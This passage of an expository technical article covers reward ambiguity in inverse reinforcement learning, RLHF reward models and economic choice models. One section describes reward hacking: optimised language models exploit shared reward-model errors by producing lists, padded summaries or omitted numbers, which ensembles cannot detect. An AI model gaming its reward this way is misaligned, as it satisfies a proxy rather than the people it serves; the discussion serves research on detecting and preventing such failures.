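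The amount of data was the same in each case, so the improvement from 0.18 to 0.03 must come from the variety of environments. Consistent with this, the training-set loss with one environment levelled off as demonstrations accumulated, and at a higher value when the environments were more diverse. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well. Variety does not guarantee a large improvement, however. In a collection where some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual, dividing the trajectories evenly among them reduced the worst loss only from 0.24 to 0.20.

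### Reward models that agree until someone optimises them

In a related example, developers train a network called a reward model on people's preferences to score responses to a prompt, then adjust a language model so that its responses score highly. The transition probabilities stay the same, but the adjusted model writes responses unlike those that people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that good predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones.

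Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models with similar accuracy can differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again changing only the seed. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and factually accurate news summaries. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

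When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, at every model size. Training a language model with reinforcement learning against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was small.

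Two reward models can differ by a constant in their scores for all responses to a prompt and still predict the same preferences and choose the same best response. These constants matter when combining models, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model uses its own constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that fixes the constants. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) examined ten reward models trained on the same data and built on the same foundation model, and found that their scores differed by more than a constant.

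Much of this disagreement is technically a problem of finite data. A language model usually gives every possible response some probability, however small, so unlimited comparisons would eventually determine every score up to one constant per prompt, provided the noise took the assumed form. But no dataset of practical size would contain enough of the unusual responses that an optimised model produces, and the developer therefore has much the same problem as if the reward were ambiguous.

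### What ensembles fix and what they miss

One remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the winner with a summary from the original language model. The larger model rated the winner higher 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it. Averaging the scores of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five from different runs raised it to 90%. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles of models from different pretraining runs.

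Ensembles did not help with errors that all their members shared. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of responses after optimisation. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

These failures may have different causes. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so a general preference for lists in the data probably doesn't explain the failure, and the reward models probably extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and optimisation greatly amplified this difference. If people chose longer summaries in quick comparisons without finding them better, the model of their behaviour was wrong, and a larger ensemble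 trained on the same choices would have the same error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimising against the average of an ensemble of n reward models gives results that approach those of optimising against the average of all the models the training process could produce. The difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore works well if that overall average is the true reward, but if it contains a shared bias, adding models only brings the result closer to that of optimising against the biased average.

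Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal this bias. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an individual part, and that these parts are independent and each have variance 1. The error of the average of J models then has variance 1 + 1/J, which is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is (J − 1)/J. It depends only on the individual errors and would be the same if the shared error were ten times as large.

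Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses makes matters worse, since a response may win because its error raised its score. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance v, the winner of K responses scores on average at most √(2v ln K) above its true quality. For 16 responses, this bound falls from 3.3 with one model to 2.6 with five, but only to 2.4 with a hundred.

The error the models share is only partly identified, because all the scores would stay the same if the true quality of some responses were higher and every model's error on them were lower by the same amount. Close agreement is therefore poor evidence that the models are right, and this evidence is weakest when they have a common origin.

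Reward models can share errors because they were trained on the same preferences or because they started from the same base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in human values between those built on Meta's Llama models and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on preference data of the same source and quantity. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour responses from their own base model, whichever preference data they learned from. Using different base models should make an ensemble's errors less alike, but it cannot remove a bias that all the base models have.

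Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A stronger model could act as a judge, but Afrin and Shihab prove that independent errors in its judgements look exactly like a shared error in the ensemble. Two judges with independent errors would solve this, because their errors cancel when one compares the ensemble's apparent mistakes under each judge. They recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate model, because two closely related language models may make the same mistakes.

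## When a learned reward does carry over

A user who wants to reuse a reward can often check in advance whether the ambiguity could do harm. The main checks need only the environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, so the user can run them before collecting any demonstrations. The checks assume a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a known noise scale, and a reward that depends only on the state and action, which avoids the problem with next-state rewards described above.

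### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over next states).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and λ is the noise scale. Enough observed choices determine the first term. The function v gives the demonstrator's expected return from each state, including the bonus for randomness. The observed choices don't constrain v, and any v gives exactly one reward that fits them.

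Counting degrees of freedom gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The choice probabilities sum to one in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

The reward formula depends on the unknown v partly through an average that is determined by the transition probabilities. If the same agent acts in a second environment with different transition probabilities, the same reward must also satisfy the formula with the new average, which can remove the ambiguity in the reward.

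### The same agent in two environments

This example adapts one from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). A boat is at the north or south end of a lake, and at each step its owner either rows or rests. The owner gets a reward of 1 for each step in the north and 0 in the south, and rowing carries no penalty, but the observer doesn't know any of these rewards. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

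On the first lake, the current takes the boat north with probability 0.75 whatever the owner does. On the second, the probability is 0.25 unless the owner rows while in the north, which raises it to 0.75.

On the first lake the owner rows half the time. Since rowing doesn't affect where the boat goes, this shows that rowing is worth exactly as much as resting in itself, but not whether the owner likes the north. On the second lake, the owner rows 64.7% of the time when in the north. That preference can only come from where rowing leads, so

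ln(0.647 / 0.353) = 0.9 × 0.5 × (v(north) − v(south)),

which gives a difference in value of about 1.35. Resting leads to the same next-state probabilities from either end of the lake, so the averages in the formula cancel and

r(north) − r(south) = ln 0.353 − ln 0.5 + 1.35 ≈ 1.

The observer has recovered the reward up to a constant, which no choice could reveal.

The general method is to write the formula once for each environment and set the two expressions equal. For every state and action, this gives

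v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average of v₁) − v₂(s) + γ₂ × (average of v₂) = λ ln π₂(a | s) − λ ln π₁(a | s),

where each average uses the transition probabilities of its own environment. The right-hand side is observable, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values. Raising the reward by a constant c raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂), which leaves every equation true. If the equations allow no other change, they determine the reward up to a constant.

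### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments determine the reward up to a constant. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with one row per state and action, and its rank is the number of independent equations. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the environments pass the test if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

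For the two lakes the required rank is 3, and the matrix is:

| State and action | v₁(north) | v₁(south) | v₂(north) | v₂(south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, row | 0.325 | −0.225 | −0.325 | 0.225 |
| North, rest | 0.325 | −0.225 | −0.775 | 0.675 |
| South, row | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0.225 | −0.325 |
| South, rest | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0.225 | −0.325 |

The last two rows are identical and the first three are independent, so the rank is 3 and the lakes pass.

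Now suppose that rowing has no effect on the second lake either. The first two rows become identical, the rank falls to 2, and the lakes fail the rank condition. The currents still differ greatly (the boat goes north 75% of the time on one lake and 25% on the other), but the owner would row half the time on each lake whether they preferred the north or the south.

Failures like this seem to need special structure. Rolland and colleagues ran the test with 100 random seeds on environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it passed every time. Two discount factors in one environment can also be enough. The second lake would pass on its own if the observer saw both a patient and an impatient owner with the same reward. It is a strong assumption that two different people share a reward, and the rank condition does not test it.

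### What the target environment needs

A user with one particular target in mind can know less about the reward. Suppose rowing is useless on both lakes, so the observer cannot tell which end the owner prefers. If the current alone also determines where the boat goes on a third lake, the owner's preference doesn't affect any choice there. The preference does matter on still water, where rowing takes the boat to the other end and resting leaves it in place.

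Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition. Extend the matrix with the equations that link the first environment to the target, which add |S| unknown values. Every reward that fits the demonstrations then gives the right noisily optimal policy in the target if and only if

rank of the extended matrix = rank of the original matrix + |S|.

The condition means that the new equations determine only the new unknowns, so watching the demonstrator in the target would reveal nothing more about the reward. With rowing useless on the first two lakes, the original rank is 2. Adding the third lake raises it to 4, which meets the condition, while adding still water raises it to 5, which does not. The condition is stricter than necessary for a user who wants only an exactly optimal policy, because rewards that imply different noisy behaviour can still agree on the best action.

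This weaker requirement matters because the full one is sometimes impossible to meet. If part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. A farmer's choices of what to plant don't show whether the farmer enjoys rain, so an observer could add any bonus for rainy days to the inferred reward without contradicting those choices. The bonus is harmless in any target environment where the weather is still outside the farmer's control, but it would matter for predicting whether the farmer would move to a wetter region.

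Rolland and colleagues confirmed this in a grid world with random wind and 400 combinations of position and wind direction. Demonstrations under four wind distributions did not determine the reward, but the learned reward still produced the optimal policy under a new distribution. They also tested a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates at random. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward, but two environments with shock sizes of 0.02 and 0.04 still passed the test for a target with a shock size of 0.6.

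### Passing by a small margin

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. If rowing on the second lake raises the chance of staying in the north by only 0.01, the rank is still 3, but the owner rows about 50.2% of the time in the north, and an owner with the opposite preference would row about 49.8%. The observer would need about 50,000 observations in the north to bring the standard error down to the gap between 50.2% and 50%. With less data, a learner could easily return the reversed reward, and a planner using that reward on still water would keep the boat in the south forever.

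Errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause a similar problem, since a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to leaving another direction free, to exceed a margin. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the margin is ε × √(2 × number of actions) × the larger discount factor, which is 1.8ε with two actions and γ = 0.9.

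Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. An environment's invisible reward changes form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. Principal angles measure how much the directions of two subspaces differ, starting with the closest pair. The first angle between two environments is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If it is small, some reward change that is invisible in one environment is almost invisible in the other. For the two lakes, the second angle is about 22° when rowing raises the chance of staying north by 0.5, and about 0.4° when rowing raises that chance by 0.01.

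Their main guarantee covers every possible transition law. Suppose that, under the learned reward, both demonstrators are within ε of optimal in their own environments. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward in any new environment then has a regret under the true reward, counting the bonus for randomness, of at most

ε / (C × sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the noise scale, the discount factor and the size of the problem. Going from 22° to 0.4° raises 1/sin²(θ/2) from about 27 to about 98,000.

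C can be extremely small. For rewards of up to 1, a noise scale of 1 and γ = 0.9, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's explicit version of the bound includes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. They acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open whether better ones are possible. For now, the angle seems more useful for comparing pairs of training environments than for predicting an actual loss.

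A second guarantee covers a reward learned in a single environment and reused in a similar one. Its bound is the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the learned reward explains the demonstrator's behavior better. The second is proportional to D² sin²θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the user considers possible and θ is now the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More data does not shrink the second term, so the bound is useful only if the user can limit the size of the rewards. Small changes in the transition probabilities produce small angles, but large changes can too. For example, the two lakes on which rowing is useless have very different currents, yet every angle between them is zero.

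Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a 6 × 6 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. They learned rewards from one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, using 1,000 to 1,000,000 trajectories from each, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle. The learned rewards then came closer to the true ones and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but the four actions reassigned to different directions. The improvement was larger with the reassigned actions. At small angles, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as one would expect if the data barely constrained it. Good results required a great many demonstrations, even on such a small grid.

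### Restricting the reward

If a second environment is not available, the user can assume more about the reward.

**State-only rewards.** Cao and colleagues prove that one environment determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions of the state have the same average over next states for every action. The second lake meets this condition when rowing has an effect, and the first does not. Some environments fail to meet it because their states alternate. If every day state leads to a night state and vice versa, then at γ = 0.9 adding 9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 10 from the reward of every night state changes no choices.

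Assuming a state-only reward can be a mistake, because the agent may also care about its actions, as in the running-cheetah benchmark, where the reward penalised effort. Behaviour can sometimes reveal this mistake. Rowing does nothing in the south of the second lake, so an owner with a state-only reward would row half the time there. If the owner rowed there only 40% of the time, either the owner would dislike rowing itself or the model of behaviour would be wrong.

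**Linear rewards.** Another option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used the firm's sales, remaining capital and new investment. Two environments then determined the reward exactly, though they had left much of it undetermined without this assumption. The list of features must be complete, however. If managers also care about the size of their workforce, the method may attribute that motive to capital or investment.

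With linear rewards, transfer can also work in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. One-way transfer cannot happen with unrestricted rewards and noisily optimal demonstrators, because the set of reward changes that don't affect the demonstrator's behavior then has the same dimension in every environment. If one environment's set contains another's, the two sets must be identical.

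**Normalised rewards.** A third approach fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This supplies the |S| missing numbers, but by assumption. If an observer of the second lake assumes that resting is worth 0 at both ends, the same behaviour implies that rowing in the north is worth 0.45 and that being there is worth nothing. On still water, a planner with this reward rows back and forth forever. Starting in the north, its true return is about 5.3, compared with 10 for staying put.

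Two recent methods rely on such a normalisation, without checking whether it is true, and address the statistical problems that remain. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward and the target's values together rather than in sequence, so that small errors from the first environment largely cancel. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from many agents with different rewards, assuming that a few shared patterns explain all their choices. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state if others do. With 128 agents, this method ran up to 13 times faster than fitting each agent separately.

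### When the demonstrator is exactly optimal

An exactly optimal expert's choices don't show how much worse the other actions are. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, therefore assume that every reward in the original environment's feasible set would also be feasible given the expert's behaviour in the target environment. They consider this assumption unavoidable unless the observer sees several environments or the expert's choices are noisy. The assumption is demanding because the feasible set is so large.

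Given that assumption, they trace how errors in the learned reward affect values in the target. These errors come from misjudging the transition probabilities or which actions the expert takes. Their effect depends on how often the policies that are best under the estimated and correct rewards visit the affected states and actions. In the simplest case, if the estimated reward is off by at most 0.01 everywhere and γ = 0.9, every policy's return is off by at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The policy that looks best then has a true return at most 0.2 below the best possible.

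## Which predictions about changed conditions survive

Economists also reuse estimated rewards in new conditions, mostly to predict how people or firms would respond to a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. They call such a prediction a counterfactual. Their dynamic discrete choice models have the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning, but they study more kinds of change, such as a subsidy, which changes the reward itself, or a ban, which removes an action. Only some of these predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data.

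### The free payoffs

Economists call the reward a payoff and write π_a(x) for the payoff of action a in state x, so π no longer stands for a policy. Choices also depend on the temporary shocks described earlier, whose distribution the observer knows. As before, A actions and X states give AX payoffs but only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities, so X payoffs stay free. Rust (1994) showed that choices don't fully identify the payoffs in these models, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out how much information is missing.

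Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, put all the missing information into the payoffs of one reference action, J. The payoffs of every other action a then follow from

π_a = A_a π_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

Here π_a lists the payoffs of action a in all X states, F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under a, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix A_a depends only on the transitions and the discount factor. The vector b_a also depends on the observed choice probabilities p. For the standard distribution of shocks, b_a = ln p_a − A_a ln p_J.

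To derive this formula, let V list the value of each state. For any action a, V equals the payoff of a, plus the discounted value of the next state, plus a correction ψ_a because a is not always the best choice. The correction is small in states where the agent nearly always chooses a and large where it rarely does. Rearranging gives π_a = (I − γF_a)V − ψ_a for every action. Solving J's equation for V and substituting the result into the other equations gives the formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use the same relation, but with the unknown values where the formula has the payoffs of one action.

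Researchers usually fix the unidentified part of the reward with a normalisation, such as setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state, but they cannot confirm the normalisation from the observed choices.

### When a prediction does not depend on them

A counterfactual specifies new payoffs as a function of the old ones, and perhaps new transition probabilities. Marking the new quantities with a tilde, the agent's new choice probabilities p̃ must satisfy

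π̃_a = Ã_a π̃_J + b̃_a(p̃).

The first formula expresses all the old payoffs in terms of π_J, so only π_J is unknown. The prediction is identified (the data determine it) exactly when p̃ stays the same as π_J varies. Theorem 1 in the paper gives a way to calculate this. Because b̃ changes whenever p̃ does, it is enough to check that the derivative of π̃_a − Ã_a π̃_J with respect to π_J is zero for every action. This is the earlier test of whether ambiguity matters, with the observed choices as the data and the new choices as the intended use.

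In many applications, the new payoffs of each action are a linear function of its old ones, π̃_a = H_a π_a + g_a. The condition is then

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a.

The known amounts g_a drop out of the condition. Its other terms come from the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the proposed change, so a researcher can check it before estimating any payoffs.

In the courier example, choices have no later consequences, so every A_a is the identity matrix and choices depend only on differences between payoffs. The courier who took the road on 60% of days values it 0.41 above the river. A toll worth 0.1 reduces this difference to 0.31, and the courier will take the road on 57.6% of days whatever the two values are. But if roadworks halve the road's value x, the new difference is x/2 − y = 0.41 − x/2, which depends on the unknown x. Since x lies between 0.41 and 1, the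 courier could take the road on anywhere from 47.6% to 55.1% of days.

In a dynamic problem, the choices reveal the difference in present value between always choosing a and always choosing J. A prediction is identified if it depends only on such differences.

### Which changes are safe

The table gives the results for payoffs of unrestricted form.

| Change | Do the data determine the new behaviour? |
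|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action but keep all states | Yes |
| Remove an action and some states | Depends on the new transition probabilities |
| Add an action | Only if it is a suitable mixture of existing ones |
| Change payoffs by different percentages | Generally not |
| Give one group another group's payoff for one action | No |
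| Give one group another group's payoffs for all actions | Only if A_a is the same for both groups |
| Change the transition probabilities or the discount factor | Only if A_a stays the same |

An addition to payoffs counts as known only if the researcher can state the amount without first estimating the payoffs. A subsidy in dollars qualifies only if the researcher also knows how much a dollar is worth relative to the shocks. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three changes to payoffs are safe under all transition probabilities: known additions, a common rescaling, and a shift of every payoff by the same amount. Any other change needs checking against the transition probabilities at hand.

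Removing an action leaves the payoffs and transitions of the remaining actions unchanged, so the calculation needs no new inputs. However, many models include the agent's last action in the state, so removing an action also removes states. The researcher may then have to decide where the agent goes when a remaining action would have led to a removed state. This problem does not arise if the state consists only of the last action and things the agent cannot influence, such as market demand, because the remaining actions never led to the removed states.

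**Adding an action.** In the closed-road problem, the new option of waiting causes the difficulty, not the loss of the road. A new option of tossing a coin between road and river would be harmless, because its value is (x + y)/2. In general, for a new action to be harmless, its payoff must combine existing payoffs with weights that sum to one, and its transitions must combine the existing transitions in a matching way.

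When payoffs change by a percentage, the size of the change is unknown because the payoffs are unknown. The prediction is identified only if the payoffs of all actions in a state change by the same percentage and the transitions meet a restrictive condition. If every state has its own percentage, the transition condition holds only when actions don't affect the next state, which leaves no dynamic problem to solve.

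These models rule out redistribution of reward among next states, but potential shaping alone makes most predictions for new transition probabilities unreliable.

### What assumptions about payoffs buy

Applied researchers rarely leave payoffs unrestricted. A common form splits the state into a part k that the agent controls, such as whether a firm is already in the market, and a part w that it does not, such as demand. The payoff is then

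θ₀(a, k) + θ₁(a, k) × Z(a, w),

where Z is a measured return such as variable profit, and θ₀ contains the costs of entering, leaving or switching. If w varies enough, the data determine θ₁. They never determine θ₀ without further assumptions.

Predictions about a change in the measured return therefore survive, because the change just adds a known amount. Predictions about a change in how w evolves also survive, although they would generally fail if payoffs were unrestricted. Many published predictions are of this second kind, such as those about more volatile demand. Predictions about changes to θ₀ or to the transitions of k still have to pass the earlier tests.

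These results rely on the assumed form being correct, and in particular on switching costs not varying with the market. This assumption may be false. In shipping, Kalouptsidi (2014) found that scrap values, the amounts owners receive for giving up their ships, vary dramatically with market conditions.

### Why welfare needs more than behaviour

If the values of both of the courier's routes double, the difference between them rises from 0.41 to 0.81, so the courier takes the road on 69.2% of days. The original choices identify this prediction, but they don't identify the courier's gain, which is about 0.26 if the river was worth nothing and 0.86 if it was worth 0.59, because they fit both river values.

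Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the change in value is identified if the condition for behaviour holds and, in addition,

H_J = (I − γF̃_J)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

This second condition holds if the change does not alter the payoffs and transitions of action J, apart from known additions. Subsidies of a known amount therefore meet both conditions, but percentage changes never do.

### Replacing bus engines

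Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager, decided when to replace bus engines. The state is the engine's mileage, x. Operating the current engine costs c(x), and replacing it costs φ(x) plus the operating cost of a new engine, c(0). Rust assumed that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and that c(0) is zero. With X possible mileage states, the first assumption supplies X − 1 restrictions and the second supplies one more, which is exactly enough to determine the payoffs.

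Rust varied the replacement cost to trace out a demand curve for engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues treat this as a percentage change, as would be appropriate if mechanics' wages rose, and show that the prediction is not identified without Rust's assumptions. Identification would require the matrix A_a for replacement to have zeros everywhere except in its first column. Such a matrix has no inverse, but A_a always has one, so the prediction is not identified whatever the transition probabilities are.

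The demand curve therefore depends on the two assumptions. The first is questionable because the net cost of a new engine may depend on the old engine's resale price, which could vary with its mileage.

### Firms entering and leaving a market

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the errors can be. In each period, a firm is either active or inactive in a market where demand is high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, leaving yields a scrap value of 10, and staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. The discount factor is 0.95. Data on costs and scrap values are rare, so researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model both ways, using the true choice probabilities to eliminate sampling error.

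With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, so the firm seems to earn a bonus for entering. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. Both sets of estimates reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly, because they differ from the truth only by potential shaping. The first set results from assigning a potential of 10 to the states in which the firm is already active, and the second from assigning them −110. The second potential is so large in magnitude because a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, paid forever, has a present value of 5.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 110.

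The table shows predictions for an inactive firm when demand is low. The firm originally enters with probability 73.0%. The number in brackets is the change in the firm's value.

| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% (+5.5) | 80.3% (+5.5) | 80.3% (+5.5) |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | 80.3% (+5.5) | 72.5% (−0.3) | 99.8% (+89.8) |
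| All demand levels become equally likely | 87.0% (+2.5) | 87.0% (+2.5) | 87.0% (+2.5) |
| Entry cost replaced by that of another market | 91.4% (+20.2) | 81.7% (+6.8) | 100% (+484.8) |

The first two changes are the same policy under the true payoffs, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But the model with no scrap value has a negative cost, so 10% off acts as a tax and the model predicts slightly less entry. The model with no fixed cost predicts that the firm will enter and leave constantly to profit from the subsidy. The prediction for the third change is safe because demand affects only variable profits, which the researcher knows.

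### Fertiliser and farmland

The third case uses data on farmland in up to 515 American counties between 2008 and 2013. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops or leave the land to pasture, hay or natural growth. The payoff depends on market returns and on how long the field has been out of crops. Owners keep cropland in crops about 85% of the time, but when a field has been out of crops for two years, they return it to crops only 1.6% of the time.

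Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two versions of the model. The first follows Scott (2013) in assuming that not planting has no switching costs or benefits, however long the field has been out of crops. The second drops this assumption and instead gets the missing levels from land sale prices, which it uses to measure the value of owning a field.

Both versions give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by roughly 5.7%. They had to agree because the change affects only the part of the payoff that the data determine.

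The other prediction is about how a fertiliser tax would affect cropland. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so the researchers represented the tax as an extra replanting cost equal to 10% of the benefit of a fallow year. The first version predicts that cropland would increase by 32%, and the second predicts that it would decrease by 16%.

They disagree because in the first version a fallow year has no benefit. Its estimated average cost of planting is $722 per acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a fallow year, so the benefit is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy. In the second version the estimates are $1,229 and $1,119, so a fallow year saves a little money.

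The second version is more plausible, and a statistical test rejects the assumption behind the first. But the second version assumes that sale prices equal the value of the land to its owner, and its estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of $284 to $4,020 for the $1,119 figure. The case is stronger evidence that the first prediction depends on an arbitrary assumption than that the second is accurate.

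### Computing bounds

A researcher who does not trust any assumption that fills the whole gap can make weaker ones and report every prediction that remains possible. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to do this for a single number of interest, such as average welfare or the share of firms in a market. They search over payoffs π and new choice probabilities p̃ for the largest value of that number, subject to three requirements:

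- π reproduces the observed choices.
- π satisfies the chosen assumptions, such as non-negative costs.
- p̃ is how the agent would behave under the changed payoffs and transitions.

A second search finds the smallest value. The payoffs that fit form a single connected set, so if the number varies continuously with the payoffs, every value in between is also possible and the result is an interval. Only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow it. The first two requirements are linear in π, but the third is nonlinear in p̃. Standard optimisation software can handle the problem even with many states.

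The interval is often narrower than one would expect from the number of free payoffs, because many policies affect only a few payoffs. If a policy changes a single parameter of a parametric model, the possible choice probabilities lie along a curve, however many states there are.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a 20% cut in entry costs in a simulated market with two levels of demand. The cut actually reduces the long-run share of time that the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because it makes leaving and re-entering cheaper. If we assume only that variable profits are known, staying out pays nothing and costs are not negative, the reduction lies between 0 and 12.4 points. Further restrictions from economic reasoning, mainly that a firm does not recover its entry cost in the first period, narrow the range to between 3.4 and 12.4 points, so the direction of the effect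 is now certain. These restrictions also rule out a scrap value of zero, which researchers commonly assume.

### An application to export subsidies

The same paper re-examines a study of Colombian knitting mills by Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007), who used data on 64 producers from 1981 to 1991. They compared subsidies for export revenue, for the fixed costs of exporting, and for the cost of starting to export. They assumed that scrap values were zero and that costs did not vary with market conditions, and found that revenue subsidies raised exports most per peso spent, followed by fixed-cost subsidies and then entry subsidies.

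The table shows the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy under weaker assumptions. The basic assumptions and the economic restrictions added to them are the same as in the simulated market.

| Subsidy | Basic assumptions | With economic restrictions | With scrap values also constant across market conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
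| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because it adds a known amount to a known profit. The economic restrictions are enough to rank it first, but ranking the other two also requires assuming that scrap values are constant. Without that assumption, firms with low export revenues might gain the most from leaving. They would then enter and leave repeatedly while firms with high revenues stayed, which would make entry subsidies more effective.

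These intervals measure only the ambiguity in the payoffs. With sampling error included, the 90% confidence interval under the strongest assumptions is 11.0 to 13.7 for fixed-cost subsidies and 5.0 to 13.6 for entry subsidies. With so few firms, the evidence for ranking one above the other is weak even if scrap values are constant. Their order may not matter to a policymaker choosing among all three subsidies, since the revenue subsidy has the highest estimate under the economic restrictions.

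### Unknown discount factors and rival firms

The classification above takes the discount factor as known. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) note in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. They show that assumptions about the shape of payoffs can narrow it down, even when the payoffs remain ambiguous. For one group of farmers in Story County, Iowa, they assumed only that planting a crop pays more when the market for it is more profitable. This assumption put the discount factor between 0.68 and 0.85, below the usual range. A prediction about these farmers that used 0.95 could be wrong even if it passed every test for free payoffs.

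Rival firms add another kind of ambiguity, because a firm's choices reveal its payoffs only as averages over what its rivals might do. Liu and Lin (2026) prove in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that observing the firm under different transition probabilities is not enough to separate these averages into payoffs for each rival action. The observer also needs to see rivals behave in different ways.

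Small differences in the rivals' behaviour are enough in principle to determine some of the payoff differences that depend on a rival's action, but they may provide very little information. In data on American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations. Even the best measured of these payoff differences had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much information.

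## Measuring the worst loss the ambiguity can cause

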